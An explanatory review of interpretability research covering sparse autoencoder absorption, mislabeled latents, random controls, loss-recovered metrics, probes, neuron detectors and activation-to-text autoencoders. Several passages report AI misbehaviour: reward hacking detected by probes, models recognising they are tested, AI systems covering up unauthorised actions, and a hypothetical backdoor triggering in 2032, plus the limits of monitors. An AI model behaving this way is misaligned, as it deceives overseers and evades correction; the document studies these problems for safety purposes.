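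### Words that start with S, except "short"

In feature splitting, a larger SAE divides a general latent into narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found two latents for words that start with L, one for capital letters and one for lower-case letters. This does little harm because both labels are still right.

They also found a more serious problem, which they called absorption. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". Another latent, which responded to forms of the word "short", activated instead.

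The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the word "short" has the vector (1, 1). With one latent for each direction, both must have the value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the vector by itself with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent must then be 0 on "short". Training favours this solution whenever one feature occurs only together with a more general one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial example with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but not when one of them occurred only alongside another.

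To check that the "short" latent had taken over signaling that the word starts with S, the researchers prompted the model to name the word's first letter. Setting that latent to zero affected the answer far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, setting it to zero had little effect. They found this absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

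A detection test is bad at catching cases where a latent labeled "words that start with S" fails to activate on a word such as "short." The test's active examples all come from passages where the latent was active, so "short" can't be among them, and a handful of random inactive passages is unlikely to include the word in a way that reveals the gap. To find the gap, researchers have to start from the concept instead of the latent, by listing words that start with S and checking each one. These gaps matter most if someone wants to use a latent to detect something like deception, since the cases it misses may follow no pattern that a person would guess.

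### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results from Claude 3 Sonnet using Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs, with labels written by a language model. They first succeeded with a latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

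A latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The latent therefore had a consistent role, since suppressing it affected the same token that activated it, but its label was wrong. People write about coffee much more often than coffins, so a labelling model that sees the passages that activate the latent most strongly could easily miss the second use.

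A latent for "coff" is not very surprising in layer 29 of 32, since the last layers of a language model deal mainly with particular tokens. But the researchers found similar labelling mistakes in the middle of the model. A latent labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded equally to exposure in photography.

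The labels also distinguished poorly between similar latents. Layer 18 had five latents with labels related to coffee. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that should suit it better than the other four, such as "WiFi" for café culture. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five cases. One of the five, labelled as about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" alone but did respond after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

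The study shows that a label can sound specific and still be wrong about an obvious case, and that nobody will notice until somebody tries that case. The researchers picked out these examples, so they don't show how common such errors are. They also don't show that the latents lack simple descriptions. "The letters 'coff'" is a good label, and a couple of well-chosen test sentences were enough to find it.

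### Random controls, interventions and uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, compare it with what the same method finds in a suitable random control, and say how uncertain it is. The paper is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The study encouraged more discipline in neuroscience, and the paper argues that interpretability needs the same discipline.

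The comparison needn't take much computation. Researchers can randomise part of a network, rotate its activations at random, or shuffle the labels of their examples, then run the same analysis again. If the real result beats all of 20 random versions, its p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. But the size of the difference matters too, because a label score of 0.90 could beat 20 controls that all score 0.88 even if training contributed very little to it.

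Several explanations may fit the evidence equally well, which is a harder problem. More data doesn't help if the available measurements can't distinguish between them, as with the two pairs of axes for the same field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or finding an experiment that would separate them. Ablation alone may not separate them, because a backup mechanism can hide the ablation's effect.

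Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument using ideas from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. They separate three kinds of claim, which need increasingly strong evidence. Take a direction that seems to be connected with a model refusing requests:

1. If its activation predicts refusals, researchers can say that the two are associated.
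2. If changing it changes how often the model refuses, they can say that it affects refusals on the kinds of prompt they tested.
3. To say that a particular answer would have been a refusal if the activation had been different, they need evidence about that very case.

A label that predicts a feature's activations on new text supports only a claim about when the feature activates. Yet researchers often write as if it showed that the feature "is" the concept in the label, or controls some behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism, or that it will work the same way on unfamiliar prompts.

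*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that these proposals suit testing a specific hypothesis better than open-ended exploration. A researcher looking through neurons for ideas doesn't need a p-value for each one. A problem arises when researchers later treat a label from that stage as an established fact.

Modest claims about what typically activates a neuron or latent remain credible despite the criticism if researchers test them on varied text and on cases chosen to prove them wrong. The tests of the coffee latent in layer 18 meet much of that standard. The claim that a latent is active whenever a concept is present, and only then, needs much more evidence and is often false.

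Claims about what a network does with a feature can also hold up if they rest on interventions that test specific predictions. Replacing Texas features with California features made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", which would be unlikely if the labels were badly wrong. The evidence for curve detectors is even stronger, because researchers used their description of the detectors to build a working version by hand.

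The claim that has held up worst is that the latents of a particular SAE are the features the model itself uses. Many latents recur across SAEs trained with different random seeds, and those are reasonable candidates for the model's features. For the rest, the evidence supports a claim about the region of activation space they share, but not about how that region is divided into individual latents.

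## How much of a model's behaviour the picture explains, and what it is useful for

A roughly correct label can be good enough for some purposes. A teacher can say that a neuron in InceptionV1 detects curves without accounting for its weak activations. But someone who wants to conclude that a model is honest because no "deception" neuron is active also needs to know what nearly everything else in the model does.

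People want descriptions of a network's internals for at least four purposes, which need very different amounts of detail.

| Purpose | What the description has to get right |
|---|---|
| Teaching how networks work | The general kind of process and its main exceptions |
| Finding the cause of one behaviour | The parts that produce that behaviour on the prompts in question |
| Monitoring or steering a model | A signal that tracks a behaviour, or a change that alters it, reliably enough to be worth using |
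| Certifying that nothing harmful is hidden | Everything that could affect the output, including on inputs nobody has tried |

The pattern-detector picture works well for teaching about image classifiers, because the curve detectors and the dog-head circuit are real examples of it. But students who take it literally may make wrong predictions. For example, they would expect a language model to break down when two of its middle layers are swapped, and it usually doesn't. Teachers can address this by mentioning a few exceptions.

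Finding the cause of one behaviour takes more evidence, but only about a small part of the model. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

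The researchers traced the drop in accuracy to the model's attention heads. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, which made the heads pay less attention to the correct answer. The researchers didn't need to know what millions of other features do to find this. Turning down the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, reversing about 87% of the drop. This might have worked even if the account of the attention heads were wrong, so they also tested other explanations, such as that the model represented the wrong answer as true.

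Monitoring can work with even less understanding. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes pick up an internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and they need little enough compute to run while the model is working. A probe that works on new cases is useful even if nobody knows how the model cheats or whether it uses the signal to do so.

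Certifying that a model is safe is much harder, because the description could leave out the harmful part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Barez and colleagues list false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of interpretability.

### Measuring the unexplained remainder

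A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. The original vector is the sum of the reconstruction and an error:

$h = \hat{h} + e$

Researchers can measure the remainder by its size. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. But the size of an error doesn't determine how much it matters, because the model may use some directions much more than others. Researchers therefore also run the model with $\hat{h}$ in place of $h$ and measure how much its loss increases.

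They often report the result as the share of the loss recovered, compared with setting the activations to zero:

$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and rises to 12 when zeros replace them. The SAE has then recovered 9.8 of the 10 points of loss, or 98%. That figure is high mostly because the model does so badly when a whole layer's activations are missing.

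Converting the loss into training compute gives a better idea of the damage. A study by OpenAI in 2020 found that loss falls very slowly as compute $C$ increases, roughly as

$L \propto C^{-0.05}$

By this formula, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes only $(2.0/2.2)^{20}$, or about 15%, of the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.0. Inserting the SAE that recovered 98% of the loss therefore degrades the model as much as cutting its training compute by about 85%.

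The best-known figure comes from Gao and colleagues, who replaced the activations at a single point in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their sparse autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. The model then did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Errors can accumulate when researchers replace several layers at once. In 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced all the MLP layers of a small language model with transcoder features, and the result predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

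The last small improvements in loss take an enormous amount of compute, so even a minor error equates to a large drop in compute on this scale. An SAE that found every feature but made all of them slightly too weak would also score badly. The result therefore doesn't show that 90% of GPT-4's features were missing.

The newer work on neurons reports smaller increases in loss. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations from a Qwen model, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the formula from 2020 applied to that model, this would still be equivalent to training it with about 43% less compute. The test left the strong activations unchanged, so it shows how much of the model's activity one can ignore on ordinary text, but not how much of it anyone has explained.

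Average loss is also a poor way to look for rare dangers. Suppose a description leaves out a mechanism that matters on only one token in a million, and the omission raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too small for any test of this kind to detect. A description could therefore be good enough for almost any scientific purpose and still leave out the mechanism a safety inspector is looking for.

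### Error terms in circuits

Researchers who trace circuits with transcoders have to deal with the same errors. In the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, the substitute for the MLP layers didn't match the original exactly. The researchers fixed this for each prompt by adding the missing part back. At every layer and token, the MLP's output becomes

$\text{output} = \text{contributions of the active features} + \text{error term}$

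The substitute then produces exactly the same answer as the original model on that prompt. But the construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is complete. An error term has no label, and the method doesn't trace where it comes from, so any path that reaches one stops there.

Suppose the score for "Austin" is 10, of which 6 points come from Texas features, 2 from features for naming a capital, and 2 from error terms. Counting only these direct contributions, the diagram explains 80% of the score. But if error terms also supply half of what activates the Texas features, only 3 of those 6 points trace back to the prompt, and the explained share falls to 50%. Longer chains of steps have more places where unexplained contributions can enter.

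Error terms at least show where an explanation is incomplete. If they contribute little to an answer, the diagram may be adequate for that answer, even if the transcoder does badly elsewhere. Diagrams for other prompts may consist mostly of error terms. This is one reason the Dallas study's estimate that about a quarter of prompts can be explained satisfactorily doesn't mean that researchers understand a quarter of the model.

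### What counts as understanding 0.01% of a model

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leading AI developers admit they don't fully understand their systems. Estimates of how much people do understand vary widely. Cammarata thinks researchers can't yet explain about 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. An estimate attributed to Hilton in October 2026 is that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models.

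Two very different estimates of how much of a model has been explained could both be right if they count different things. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, each neuron can in principle affect any neuron in a later layer, which makes roughly 100 billion pairs. If researchers had a perfect description of every neuron and had worked out the connections in 10 million of these pairs, they would have explained 100% of the neurons and 0.01% of the pairs.

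Counting pairs probably makes the remaining work look larger than it is, since most pairs hardly interact, whereas counting neurons makes it look smaller, because a list of what each part does doesn't explain how the parts work together. Researchers could also measure the share of prompts for which they can predict the model's answer from its internals, or the share of the loss that their descriptions recover. Each measure would give a different percentage for the same state of knowledge.

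Hilton's work suggests a strict standard for explanation. He is vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center, and *Returning to ARC* describes the centre's plan to find mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and use them to detect and address misalignment. For that purpose, a label that fits a neuron's strongest activations is only a beginning. But nobody can check a figure such as 0.01% without a unit, so a figure that lacks one is best read as a judgement that nearly all the work remains.

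### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Researchers can avoid the question of coverage by checking whether a method helps with a practical task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had failed such a test. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' chatbot prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. The team compared ordinary linear probes, which read the model's activations directly, with probes that read SAE latents.

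The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, the probe did well on prompts like its training examples but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and these probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts too. So the reconstructions lacked some of the information about harmful intent that the probes needed, which helps to explain the earlier result. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, but still used SAEs as one tool among others and found them helpful for spotting problems in datasets.

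The result covers one task, which suits probes because the team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. One team member compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, saying they can give a useful first look at a model but often divide things in inconvenient ways. On this view, SAEs can help researchers form a hypothesis, but a method trained on labelled data will usually test it better.

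A developer of an SAE-based method called SHIFT agreed that SAEs had disappointed people who hoped for a complete list of a model's features, but argued that they are still useful when the available data can't separate what researchers want a model to learn from something else. For example, if every professor in a collection of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier trained on it may learn gender instead of profession. With SHIFT, a person looks through the SAE features the classifier uses and switches off the ones about gender, without needing any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

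This example supports labelled features better than harmful intent does, because an ordinary probe trained on the same biographies would learn the same confusion. The demonstration was less impressive than the argument, though, because deleting gendered words also worked well, as the developer acknowledged. Researchers who know about such a problem can also often collect better data.

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had shifted more generally from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where researchers can measure their progress (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Researchers reduced this recognition by steering the model's activations, and simple steering worked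 better than more complicated methods.

### Neurons as ready-made detectors

Probes need labelled examples, and SAEs need compute-intensive training. A model's own neurons need neither, so they could be useful even if they are somewhat less accurate. Shone and Dunlap tested this in November 2026 on models with publicly available weights.

Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the J-lens readings of their output vectors. The chosen neurons were then used to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

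The comparison with keywords matters because a neuron that only detected particular words would have no advantage over a word search. The comparison with classifiers is harder to interpret because people define the category "harmful", and a classifier learns their definition from labelled examples. A neuron may respond consistently to something slightly different, such as all talk of weapons, including in history books. Its name can therefore be roughly right even if it is not a good detector of the named category.

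To steer the models, Shone and Dunlap added the neurons' output vectors directly to the residual stream, regardless of context. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The result fits the view that single neurons carry usable meanings, though many other directions can also steer a model.

These results make neurons a sensible place to start when a new problem appears and nobody has collected examples of it. With enough labelled examples, a trained classifier is usually the better detector. Neither method requires researchers to understand the rest of the model.

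### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards nearer-term uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and partial answers have become more urgent.

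One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators then want to know what information led to a particular action, and the output may not show this.

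Lindsey considers translating activations into text one of the more tractable approaches. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do it, using two copies of the language model under study:

1. The first copy takes an activation vector and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy takes only the description and produces a vector.
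3. Training rewards both copies when the new vector is close to the original.

This resembles an SAE, but with a passage of text instead of a list of latents. Nobody has to label anything afterwards, and a sentence can also express who did what to whom.

However, training rewards a good reconstruction whether or not the description is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a phrase produces the right vector but means something else to a reader. Starting both from an ordinary language model makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main examples with other methods.

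They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions mentioned that the model was being evaluated, although the model's own output didn't. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

Such descriptions are more useful for monitoring a model than for certifying it. They show what information is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it or what the model will do next. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

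### Inputs that nobody has tested

Monitors and labels both depend on the data that researchers used to build and test them, which may not resemble the situations that matter most for safety. testingthewaters suggests testing explanations on several unusual kinds of text:

- patterns the model has never seen and has to learn from the prompt
- random words strung together
- rare tokens known to make models behave strangely
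- system prompts and other documents that get special emphasis in training
- attempts to get around a model's safety rules

The essay also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Knowing that a neuron labelled "Colorado" is active in a text about Colorado adds little to what a reader can already see from the text.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) makes a related point about rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one prompt in a million. A test with 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, but it would happen about ten times in 10 million user prompts. If the kind of prompt that triggers it became a thousand times as common, it would happen about 10,000 times. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No realistic amount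 of testing on present-day prompts would reveal the problem, and a label based on the passages that most activate the relevant neuron might not mention it either.

The best reply is that this is a reason to look inside the model, since testing only its outputs has the same weakness. A network's weights are the same whatever the input, so researchers who know how the weights produce a behaviour can work out what should happen on inputs they have never tried. Gurnee and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used what they had learned about certain attention heads to disrupt Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks.

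A model used Tigges and colleagues' descriptions to write new passages that strongly activated the neurons. This is further support, because it shows that the descriptions apply beyond the examples they came from. But the new passages contained more of what each neuron was supposed to detect, so they don't show whether something quite different, such as a hidden trigger, would also activate it.

The reply is therefore strong for explanations of how a mechanism works, but weak for labels that only summarise past activations. Hilton also thinks that looking inside models is more promising than testing outputs, but the evidence so far comes from a much easier problem. Hilton's team estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Their methods did better than plain random sampling, but these models are far smaller than the ones people would want to certify.
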